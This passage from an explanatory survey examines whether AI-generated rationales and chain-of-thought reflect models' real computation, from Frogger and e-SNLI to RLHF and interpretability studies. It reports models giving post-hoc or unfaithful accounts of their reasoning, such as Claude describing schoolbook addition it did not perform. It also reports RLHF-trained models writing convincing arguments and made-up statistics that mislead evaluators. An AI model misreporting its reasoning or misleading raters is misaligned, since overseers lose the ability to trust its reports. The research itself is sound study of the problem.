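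Unlike a rationale, advice given in language can be part of the reason for an agent's move. In the *Frogger* experiments by Harrison and colleagues, a network learned to map sentences to states and actions, the reverse of rationale generation, and its output served as advice while an agent was learning. The chance that the agent would try an action was proportional to the product of two probabilities, one based on its Q-values and the other on the advice.

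### When a rationale is true anyway

A rationale produced independently of the process it describes may still be correct by coincidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, separates two requirements for a report about an internal state. The report must be accurate, meaning true, and grounded, meaning that it depends on the state and would change if the state were different. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a language model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for such models, because it was trained to use the phrase and not because it inspected its own architecture.

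A *Frogger* rationale about avoiding cars would be accurate for a program that checks each square for cars before it moves. But it wouldn't be grounded, because the generator would produce the same sentence if that program were replaced with one that always moves right.

A rationale can also be right more often than coincidence would suggest, because the state and action may be strong evidence of how the agent chose the action. Suppose half of all *Frogger* agents have learned to avoid cars, and the other half choose at random among the five possible actions. On a board where only a step to the right is safe, the first group always goes right, and the second group does so one time in five. Five out of six agents that go right are therefore avoiding cars, so a generator that always gives this reason for going right will be correct about 83% of the time without receiving any information from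 inside the agent.

An observer who knew the same facts about the two groups could do just as well by looking at the board. The rationale can help a novice who doesn't notice the cars, but it can't add information about the process beyond what the state and action contain.

Language models' reports about themselves can have the same weakness. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares the issue to hunger, which you can feel directly but other people have to infer from outward signs. It calls this difference "privileged access", a term from philosophy.

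Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, looked for privileged access in four language models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote a sentence, then judged whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. When the instructions asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always said the temperature was high, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate about themselves than other models given the same instructions and sentence. They seem to have judged from the text, which anyone could read. A language model does have internal states that it might use in such a report, whereas the *Frogger* generator is a separate network that receives only the outward signs.

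### What adding the agent's values would change

Giving the generator the agent's Q-values, or the activations of its network if it has one, would make a faithful rationale possible, but the training would still not favor one. The input would become (s, a, z), where z is the added information. The rationale could then depend on the agent's process, so the two agents that both go right could receive different rationales.

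The generator's target is h, the explanation that a human player gave. The player never saw the agent's Q-values, so for any given board and move, what the player said has nothing to do with them:

p(h | s, a, z) = p(h | s, a)

The left-hand side is the best possible prediction of the player's words from the enlarged input. It equals the best prediction without the Q-values, so a perfectly trained generator could ignore the Q-values and predict the words just as well.

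A real network, trained on 2,000 examples, might use the agent's internal values anyway. A value of −10 for stepping left is a convenient sign of a car on the left, and players often mention nearby cars. Changing that internal value might then change the rationale, but the network would be using it as a clue to what a person would say about the board.

The difference matters when the agent has a quirk. Suppose it died several times near the left edge early in training, hasn't gone there since, and still assigns low values to moving left on boards where that is safe. A faithful rationale for going right would mention those deaths. No human player would give this explanation, so training would push its probability towards zero. The generator would score better in training by saying that the frog wanted to be nearer the centre.

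Experiments on language models show that access to activations isn't enough in practice either. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which one model receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in English. On six sets of factual questions, the better of two methods averaged 64% with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the same model averaged 64% when it received the original text and no activations.

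Li and colleagues then tested which model's knowledge the answers contained. They made up people with invented countries, foods and games, and trained only the model that supplied the activations on these facts. Both methods scored zero on questions about them. In a separate test, they trained only the verbalizer on such facts, so the activations came from a model that had never learned them. A verbalizer that faithfully described those activations should have scored zero, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 50%, depending on the method and the question.

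These were fairly small models, and the verbalizers had not learned from people explaining their own actions. Even with direct access to another model's internal state, the verbalizers often answered from their own knowledge. A *Frogger* generator with access to the Q-table could likewise answer from what it had learned from players, unless its training also penalized it for misreporting the table's values.

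## Generators that justify a label already chosen

The *Frogger* generator received a move that a player or an agent had already made. Many researchers who wanted to explain classifiers used the same arrangement. A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and picks a label y. A label-conditioned generator then receives both and writes a reason e for that label, so it learns p(e | x, y). A designer can add one to a finished classifier without changing any of the classifier's labels. But the generator writes its reason after the classifier has picked the label, so the reason can't have influenced that choice.

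### Reasons for a bird's species

In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues built a system that identifies the species of a bird in a photograph and then writes a sentence to justify that label. Its classifier picks the right species out of 200 for 84% of photographs. The generator receives the predicted species and the classifier's description of the image, which is a list of numbers, and writes the sentence word by word.

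Hendricks and colleagues wanted each sentence to be true of the photograph and to single out the species. Training therefore minimizes a loss with two parts:

L = L_R − λ · E[R]  where  L_R = −Σ log p(next word | earlier words, I, C)

I is the image and C is the species. The relevance loss L_R falls as the generator gives higher probability to the words a person used for that photograph. L_R alone would allow sentences such as "This is a white bird with grey wings", which is accurate but fits many species. The second part discourages such sentences. The generator produces a complete sentence, and another network predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward R is p(C | sentence), the probability this network gives to the right species. E[R] is the average reward over sentences the generator might produce, and λ sets how much that average counts.

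The generator picks words one at a time, so a small change in its weights doesn't change a sentence smoothly. The researchers therefore used a standard reinforcement learning method, which raises the probability of each sampled sentence in proportion to its reward.

The guessing network identified the species from 22% of new sentences written by people, but from 59% of the full system's sentences. The generator had an advantage because it received the species as an input and training rewarded it for conveying it.

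The people who wrote the training sentences were describing birds, and Hendricks and colleagues stress that the sentences don't say why an image belongs to a class. The sentences don't name the species either, according to *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues, 2017). The system adds "This is a Kentucky warbler because" from a template, and the generator supplies only the description that follows.

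### Features the bird doesn't have

The reward p(C | sentence) doesn't depend on the image, so mentioning a red eye earns the same reward whether or not the bird in the photograph has one. The relevance loss does involve the image, but it also lets the generator predict words from the species label. If most sentences about a species mention a red eye, the label is good evidence for those words.

Hendricks and colleagues saw this as an advantage. A generator that might mistake a red eye for a red eyebrow could use the species to infer which was more likely. But the same inference goes wrong when a bird lacks a feature typical of its species or the classifier has named the wrong species.

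The researchers showed this by changing the label while keeping the photograph. For a cliff swallow with the correct label, the generator described a black crown, a brown wing and a white breast. When they changed the label to "painted bunting", it produced "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head". The photograph still had some influence. With the same false label, the description of a yellow-orange Baltimore oriole included red and yellow, which are close to the bird's own colours.

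Two experienced birdwatchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full system did best, with an average rank of 2.78. A version that received only the species, not the photograph, came second at 2.92. It gave every bird of a species the same sentence, so for downy woodpeckers it mentioned a red spot on the head even when the bird in the photograph had none. The averages are close and come from only two judges, but they suggest that a sentence can seem like a good explanation mainly because it fits the label.

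Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, gave a clear example of the problem. The earlier system had mentioned the "orange beak" of a pigeon guillemot whose beak was black. Their solution was a phrase-critic, a network that checks sentences against the photograph. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, describe the full method:

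1. The original generator produces 100 candidate sentences.
2. A program splits each sentence into phrases such as "red beak".
3. Another network finds the region of the photograph that best matches each phrase and scores the match.
4. The critic combines the phrases, regions and scores into one number for the sentence.
5. The system discards awkward sentences and outputs the remaining one with the highest number.

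To train the critic, the researchers paired true sentences with copies that had a detail changed, for example from "red head" to "black head". If S⁺ is the critic's score for the true sentence and S⁻ its score for the altered one, the loss is max(0, S⁻ − S⁺ + 1), which is zero only if the true sentence scores at least 1 higher.

On 2,000 photographs, annotators found every phrase correct in 62% of the sentences the critic chose, compared with 52% when the system took the most fluent candidate. (The paper's running text gives 60% and 51%.) Many errors remained, such as a sentence that described a bird's beak as red when the beak was black and the bird was holding a red fruit.

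Even with a perfect critic, the sentences would accurately describe the bird but not necessarily how the classifier recognized it. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this and called their sentences "rationalizations".

Vedantam and colleagues used label conditioning to contrast two species. Their method runs one generator twice, once with the correct label and once with the label of a similar species, and favours words that are likely with the correct label but unlikely with the other. For a black-throated blue warbler, an ordinary caption began with the white belly. A black-and-white warbler also has a white belly, so the method suppressed "white" and the caption began with the blue throat. This is useful for teaching people to tell birds apart, which was one of the researchers' aims. They said they weren't trying to rationalize a classifier's decisions.

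### Explaining a logical verdict

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations that people wrote for the labels in the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. In one pair, the premise describes a man leaning over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. The label is entailment, and the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

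Camburu and colleagues showed annotators the correct label before asking them to explain it. The annotators highlighted the words they thought essential to the label, then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. Because they were justifying a label they had been given, their explanations don't record how they would have chosen one themselves. The researchers checked 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of about 10%.

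Their first system predicts a label and then explains it. It turns the premise and hypothesis into two lists of numbers, u and v, and combines these into the features

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

where ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. A classifier uses f to pick the label. The generator also receives f, with the label as the first word of its output. During training this is the correct label, and afterwards it is whatever the classifier picked. Training minimizes

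L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

The explanation loss is much larger than the label loss because it adds up errors over many words, and α compensates for the difference. Camburu and colleagues chose α = 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy on held-out data.

The system labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same classifier without explanations. Camburu and colleagues concluded that explanations need not reduce accuracy. The classifier labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only 34.68% of the explanations for those 80 were correct, counting partial credit.

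The system looked much better when scored with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a generated text shares with reference texts. Measured against two human explanations of each pair, the system's explanations scored 22.40 and a third human explanation scored 22.51, though about two-thirds of the system's explanations were wrong. People explain the same label in such different words that even good explanations overlap little. Camburu and colleagues therefore rejected BLEU for this task and relied on human judgement.

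Even a correct explanation doesn't show how the classifier reached its label. SNLI contains accidental clues, such as the word "sleeping", which appears mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premises. A network that receives only the hypothesis can label about 67% of pairs correctly. Suppose a classifier answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "sleeping". The generator can then write that a person cannot eat and sleep at the same time, which is a sound argument that the classifier never used.

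Camburu and colleagues showed that clues in the hypothesis are far less useful for writing explanations than for predicting labels. When they trained a generator on the hypothesis alone, about 7 of its first 100 explanations were correct, while a similar network got 66 of the labels right. A correct explanation is therefore good evidence that the generator used the premise, but the classifier may not have. In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu points out that the generator has no access to the classifier's inner workings. The two share the features f, but the loss doesn't compare the explanation with how the classifier used them.

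### When the label is wrong

The 34.68% figure excludes pairs that the classifier labelled incorrectly, because Camburu and colleagues reasoned that a generator conditioned on a wrong label would not produce a correct explanation. Such a generator instead produces an argument for the wrong label.

One premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street, facing the camera. The hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture. The correct label is entailment, but the classifier predicted neutral. The generator then wrote that being in the middle of a street "doesn't mean they are posing for a picture". That explanation is reasonable on its own, but it omits the best evidence against the neutral label, which is that the men are facing the camera.

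Camburu and colleagues suggested that the network answered "neutral" because it had overlooked this fact. The design doesn't support that conclusion, because the generator wrote its sentence after receiving the label, and mentioning the camera would have weakened the case for that label. The omission could be a result of the wrong label instead of its cause.

Training makes this behaviour likely because the generator sees only correct labels with explanations that annotators wrote to support them, and never sees one written against the label. If it learns how people justify a given label, it will also produce justifications for the classifier's mistakes. Some of these are obviously bad. When the classifier wrongly chose "contradiction" for a pair about firefighters leaving a subway station, the generator produced a garbled claim about what they could not do "at the same time", a phrase that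 annotators often used for contradictions. A more fluent generator would make such mistakes harder to notice, which is a more serious problem in medical uses such as reading chest X-rays.

### Writing the explanation first

Camburu and colleagues also reversed the order, in a design they called explain-then-predict. One network writes an explanation from the two sentences without receiving a label. Another picks the label from the explanation alone. The probability of a label y and explanation e for a pair x is then

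- p(y | x) · p(e | x, y) if the label comes first;
- p(e | x) · p(y | e) if the explanation comes first.

In the second case, the sentence pair can affect the label only through the explanation. This works for e-SNLI because the explanations usually reveal the label, which a network could recover from the human explanations 96.83% of the time. It wouldn't work if the same explanation fit more than one label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park".

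| System | Label accuracy | Correct explanations, where the label was right | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – | – |
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.68% | 22.40 |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.80% | 24.14 |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 27.58 |

The best explanation-first version lost about two points of label accuracy but nearly doubled the share of correct explanations. The change in order probably wasn't the only reason for this gain, because Camburu and colleagues tuned the explanation-first versions for their explanations and the label-first system for its labels. Attention also accounts for much of the gain.

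Some researchers have argued that explain-then-predict gives more assurance that a correct label comes from the right reasons. The explanation is a cause of the label, so editing it can change the label. But this doesn't show why the network that generates the explanation wrote what it did.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argued in *NILE* that the design still resembles explaining a decision afterwards. The first network must already have inferred the correct label to write an explanation of it. Explanations for different labels also tend to have different forms. Annotators often wrote "X implies Y" for entailment, "just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral, and "one cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction. The second network may only have to recognize the form to predict the label.

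The clue "sleeping" could therefore still decide the answer. It might lead the first network to begin its explanation with "one cannot", and the second network might then answer "contradiction" whatever words came next. The label would depend on the explanation's opening words rather than its argument.

### Explanations that contradict each other

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) found that the first network's explanations for different pairs sometimes contradicted each other, which suggests that it wasn't applying stable knowledge about the world. One premise was about a man in a red jacket who is snowboarding. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the system answered "entailment" and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside". For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it answered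 "contradiction" and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside".

To find such pairs, Camburu and colleagues first created statements that contradicted one of the system's explanations, either by removing "not" or by switching to the form usually used for another label. They gave the premise and each contradictory statement to a network they had trained to work backwards, which generated a hypothesis that might lead the system to produce that statement. They then gave this hypothesis to the original system and checked whether its explanation matched the contradictory statement exactly.

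Researchers started from 9,824 test examples and found 540 distinct pairs of inconsistent explanations. They judged 82% of a sample to involve realistic hypotheses, which implies about 443 realistic pairs, a success rate of roughly 4.5%. This rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would notice a contradiction, since the researchers found none when they read dozens of explanations by hand. The search also missed any contradiction that didn't exactly match the wording it looked for. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) introduced a faster and more general search that finds more contradictions.

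An inconsistency doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a system that answers two questions about one photograph, and says in one explanation that there is a dog and in the other that there isn't. The system might have detected the dog only while processing the first question, in which case both explanations would be faithful and the fault would be in the decision process. In the snowboarding case, each explanation did determine its label, because the second network had no other input. But the system evidently wasn't reasoning from a fixed fact about snowboarding. Kumar and Talukdar took such cases to support their view that the network in effect chooses a label while generating the explanation.

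### One explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, generates an explanation for each possible label before it chooses one. They trained three copies of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, one each on explanations for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Each copy generates explanations only for its own label, so at least two of the three explanations support a wrong answer. Another network, the explanation processor, scores each explanation together with the sentence pair, and the highest score decides the label.

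This encourages the processor to compare the arguments, but it could still identify the label from the form of an explanation, judge from the sentence pair whether that label was right, and ignore the argument itself. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar also trained the processor to prefer the real explanation to random explanations for other pairs with the same label.

They tested whether the extra training worked by replacing each explanation with a random one for the same label. Without the extra training, accuracy in one version fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the processor barely used the content of the explanations. With it, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to chance for three labels.

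When Kumar and Talukdar removed the sentence pair and kept only the explanations, the version without the extra training still got 69.4% right, compared with 46.1% for the version with it. This cruder test would have misled them by making the version without the extra training seem to rely more on its explanations. They concluded that researchers need tests designed around the shortcuts a particular task allows.

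Kumar and Talukdar compared NILE, in which the explanation could affect the label, with a system that chose a label from the sentence pair and then printed the matching explanation. The comparison system's accuracy was 91.5%, slightly above NILE's 90.7% to 90.9%. Where the labels were right, annotators judged about 90% of the explanations correct for both systems, so readers could not have told whether a system's explanations could affect its labels.

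NILE's test shows that the label depends on the explanation's content, but not why the processor scores one explanation above another. The generators also still learned from explanations written by people who already knew the answer.

### The same designs in language models

Both orders remain in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a language model that outputs a label and then its explanation as one sequence. Models that write out their reasoning before answering use the explain-first order, but they still have the question as input when they answer, unlike the second network in explain-then-predict.

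Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether language models settle on an answer before they start reasoning. They recorded the activations of five fairly small models just before the first word of reasoning. On most tasks, a simple calculation from these activations distinguished future "yes" answers from "no" answers with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On logical deduction, it scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning improved accuracy most on that task, so the models probably worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

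Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. This often changed the answer, and the reasoning changed to support the new one. One model that had answered a sports question correctly now wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In other cases a model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its correct answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. But removing the reasoning changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. A model may follow an argument it is given even if it didn't need one to reach its original answer.

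Label conditioning has also become a way to make training data. Good answers to questions are easier to find than step-by-step solutions, so developers give a model both the question and the answer and let it write the reasoning in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the answer influences this reasoning. If Q is the question, A the answer and R the reasoning so far, the influence at each word is

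H(next word | Q, R) − H(next word | Q, A, R)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model assigns all probability to one next word. The difference is large when giving the model the answer makes the next word much easier to predict.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced how many of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but raised the answer's influence on each word from 47.5 to 52.5 on the researchers' rescaled measure. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Having the model first write an abstract outline, with steps such as "plan" and "evaluate", reduced the influence to 33.3.

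A model that learns from such reasoning must later solve problems without the answer. When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary answer-conditioned reasoning, its score on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 70.0 to 33.3. Part of the drop came from the training questions, which contained little mathematics at that level. The model scored 44.2 when it was trained on the same questions with reasoning from a model trained to use outlines, so the way the reasoning was written caused some of the drop, but probably not most of it.

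## Language models trained on human explanations and human approval

Ehsan, Hendricks, Camburu and their colleagues deliberately trained systems on human explanations. Developers of general language models create rationalization generators without intending to. They first train the model to predict text that people have written, which includes many explanations. Then they train it on answers that people, or models standing in for people, prefer. Neither stage rewards the model for giving explanations that match its own computation.

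### Learning to explain by predicting text

The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the network to minimize −log p(next word | earlier words) over an enormous collection of text. Ehsan and colleagues used the same loss for *Frogger*, where the input was the board and move rather than preceding text. If a passage gives the answer to a sum and continues with "because", the model scores well by continuing as a person would. A person would be describing their own method, or the one they learned at school, not the model's.

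A language model produces both the answer and the reason, so it has access to internal states that the *Frogger* generator couldn't access. But access alone doesn't make training favour a faithful explanation, just as giving the *Frogger* generator the Q-values would not.

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, tested how well GPT-3 could explain answers after pretraining alone. They used a version that OpenAI hadn't trained to follow instructions. Their prompt contained 8 to 24 examples, each with a question, the correct answer and an explanation. It ended with a new question and its correct answer, and GPT-3 continued the pattern by writing an explanation. For example, one prompt ended with the premise that a dog is carrying an object in the snow and the claim, marked false, that the dog is asleep in its dog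 house. GPT-3 wrote, "A dog cannot carry something while asleep".

Crowdworkers then compared GPT-3's explanations with ones that other crowdworkers had written for three datasets. CoS-E and ECQA explain answers to common-sense questions, and e-SNLI, from Camburu and colleagues, explains logical verdicts. Each cell below gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred GPT-3's explanation, then the percentage in which they preferred the human one. The rest were ties.

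| Dataset | Examples from the dataset | Examples by the researchers | Researchers' examples, plus a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 7.2 | 93.5 / 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 49.6 | 43.2 / 49.9 |

The crowdworkers' explanations in CoS-E were easy to improve on. One question described apples falling off a tree and asked what this was an example of. The answer was "math problem", and the crowdworker's explanation was "webmath is designed to help you solve". But GPT-3's explanations also matched those in ECQA once the researchers replaced the crowdworkers' examples in the prompt with better ones of their own.

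The filter in the last column was a second language model. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each question, and three crowdworkers judged whether each was acceptable. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained the filter on about 4,500 of these explanations per task, then used it to select the highest-scoring of the five. On common-sense questions, all three crowdworkers accepted the filter's choice 59.9% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the explanation GPT-3 rated most probable and 30.6% for a random choice.

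Filters that received only the explanation still reached 47% to 50%. Much of what made an explanation acceptable could therefore be predicted without the question or answer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also had GPT-3 answer the questions itself. It got 50.8% of the common-sense questions and 46% of the logical ones right, so about half of its explanations for the correct answers supported an answer it would not have given. Raters thought about as well of these explanations as of those for answers it had chosen. The researchers pointed out that GPT-3 may have had some knowledge that supported the correct answer even when it chose another, but they still advised against using its explanations in practice.

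### What approval rewards

Wiegreffe and colleagues' filter selects from finished explanations and leaves GPT-3 unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to change the model itself. Typically, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each response a number r, so that its numbers predict the raters' choices:

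P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))  where  sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards.

Suppose a user asks a model how it reached an answer, and a reward model scores two possible explanations. The faithful but awkward one gets 0.4, and the unfaithful but fluent one gets 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the unfaithful explanation wins about 69% of comparisons. Training then makes explanations like it more common.

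Faithfulness affects the outcome only if the rater can detect it. If raters recognize the unfaithful explanation in a fraction d of comparisons and always reject it when they do, the faithful one wins 0.31 + 0.69d of the time. Raters would therefore have to recognize the unfaithful explanation in about 28% of comparisons for the two to win equally often.

Raters can catch an explanation that contradicts itself or doesn't fit the answer. But if two explanations are coherent and support the answer, raters can't tell from the text alone which one describes the computation that produced it. Neither can a reward model that receives only the prompt and the response, or a language model that replaces the human raters but reads the same text. Developers who want faithful explanations therefore have to reward faithfulness separately.

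### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied a related problem, in which preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. In the first task, a model answered a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. In the second task, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests.

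The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The table shows the change in how often evaluators approved the model's output, and how often they accepted wrong output before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong output accepted before | Wrong output accepted after |
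|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

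Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that this experiment has serious flaws. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models didn't receive the story at all. Under these conditions, the model could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. When they reran the original setup, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

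They then repeated the training with the general reward, this time giving both models the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues argue that developers with limited computing power often truncate text, and say they themselves withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

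The critique is convincing on the size of the effect, and Wen and colleagues' numbers are a poor guide to how often ordinary preference training makes models misleading. But the flaw Chandna and colleagues found is hard to avoid when a model explains its own computation, because developers can't simply show raters the computation as they could the full story.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of a model whose explanation differs from its computation. Researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They identified features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these affected one another and the answer.

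The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other found the last digit from the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these gave 95.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude was right that the 6 and the 9 determined the last digit. But it didn't mention that the network got the first digit by combining that result with an estimate.

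Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. Preference training would probably not correct the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method. A rater who knows arithmetic can check every step of the schoolbook explanation, and would find it strange to read an accurate one about estimates and memorized last digits.

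This is a single example from an older model. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so the network could have been doing other things that the researchers didn't detect.

### When written reasoning affects the answer

Claude explained the sum after answering, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, a practice known as chain of thought, and this reasoning can influence the answer. But a model can also get the answer directly from the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that the reasoning may then look sound and agree with the answer without having contributed to it.

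In Anthropic's study, researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, which matched its written reasoning. But when it needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it worked backwards from a hint that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

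Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether the model used it to reach the answer or to justify an answer it already had. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to reason after the fact. One problem was to find how many swaps would make the string 10001111001110 alternate between 0 and 1. This is impossible because the string has eight 1s and six 0s. The researchers included the answer, −1, in the prompt and asked for "plausible reasoning" to support it. They used the same reasoning texts to train an ordinary model that didn't receive the answers, so the texts themselves don't show whether a model was given the answer.

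Researchers can instead change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the result depended heavily on how hard the questions were for the model:

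| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had altered numbers in the mathematics problems and sentences in the others, so they ran further tests to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the type of change. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task. The researchers attributed almost all the variation to difficulty, but the type of change seems to matter more than that, because altered sentences caused errors in only 19% to 24% of cases on a group of computational tasks that included the same arithmetic.

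A correct answer after an altered step is also ambiguous, because the model might have ignored its written reasoning or read it closely enough to catch the mistake. Jia and Mu had another language model sort these cases, and the proportion it classed as ignoring the change ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. The errors are stronger evidence, since a model that adopts a false step and gets the wrong answer has probably used that step.

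In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. At each point in a model's reasoning, they tried to predict its final answer in two ways. One used a probe, a small network trained on the model's activations. The other used a monitor, another language model that was given the reasoning written so far.

On questions that mostly required recall, the probe could predict the answer almost immediately, well before the monitor could. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improved, so a score near zero means the written reasoning kept pace with the model's internal state. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and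 0.227, a smaller contrast.

Even on difficult questions, however, some of the reasoning may not contribute to the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that about 32% to 67% of the reasoning on hard benchmarks came after the model's predicted answer last changed. Boppana and colleagues could cut about 30% of the reasoning on the science questions without losing much accuracy. A single chain of thought can therefore begin as part of the computation and continue after the answer has settled. The later part may still be useful as a check, since it might have exposed a mistake if there had been one.

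### Reasoning that is used but doesn't explain

Even when a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, that reasoning may not explain how the model reached the answer. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) ask readers to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing their memory every ten seconds. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, but not every calculation behind them, and might use abbreviations nobody else would understand.

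A language model works in a similar way. If Sₖ is the text so far and M is the model, each cycle adds one token:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means attaching the new token to the end. Apart from the text, nothing carries over that the model couldn't recompute from it. Levy and colleagues therefore describe reasoning tokens as the state of a computation, meaning the information it needs to continue. A state doesn't have to record how the computation got there.

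Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, which appear in many counting problems. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, and the last step is

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

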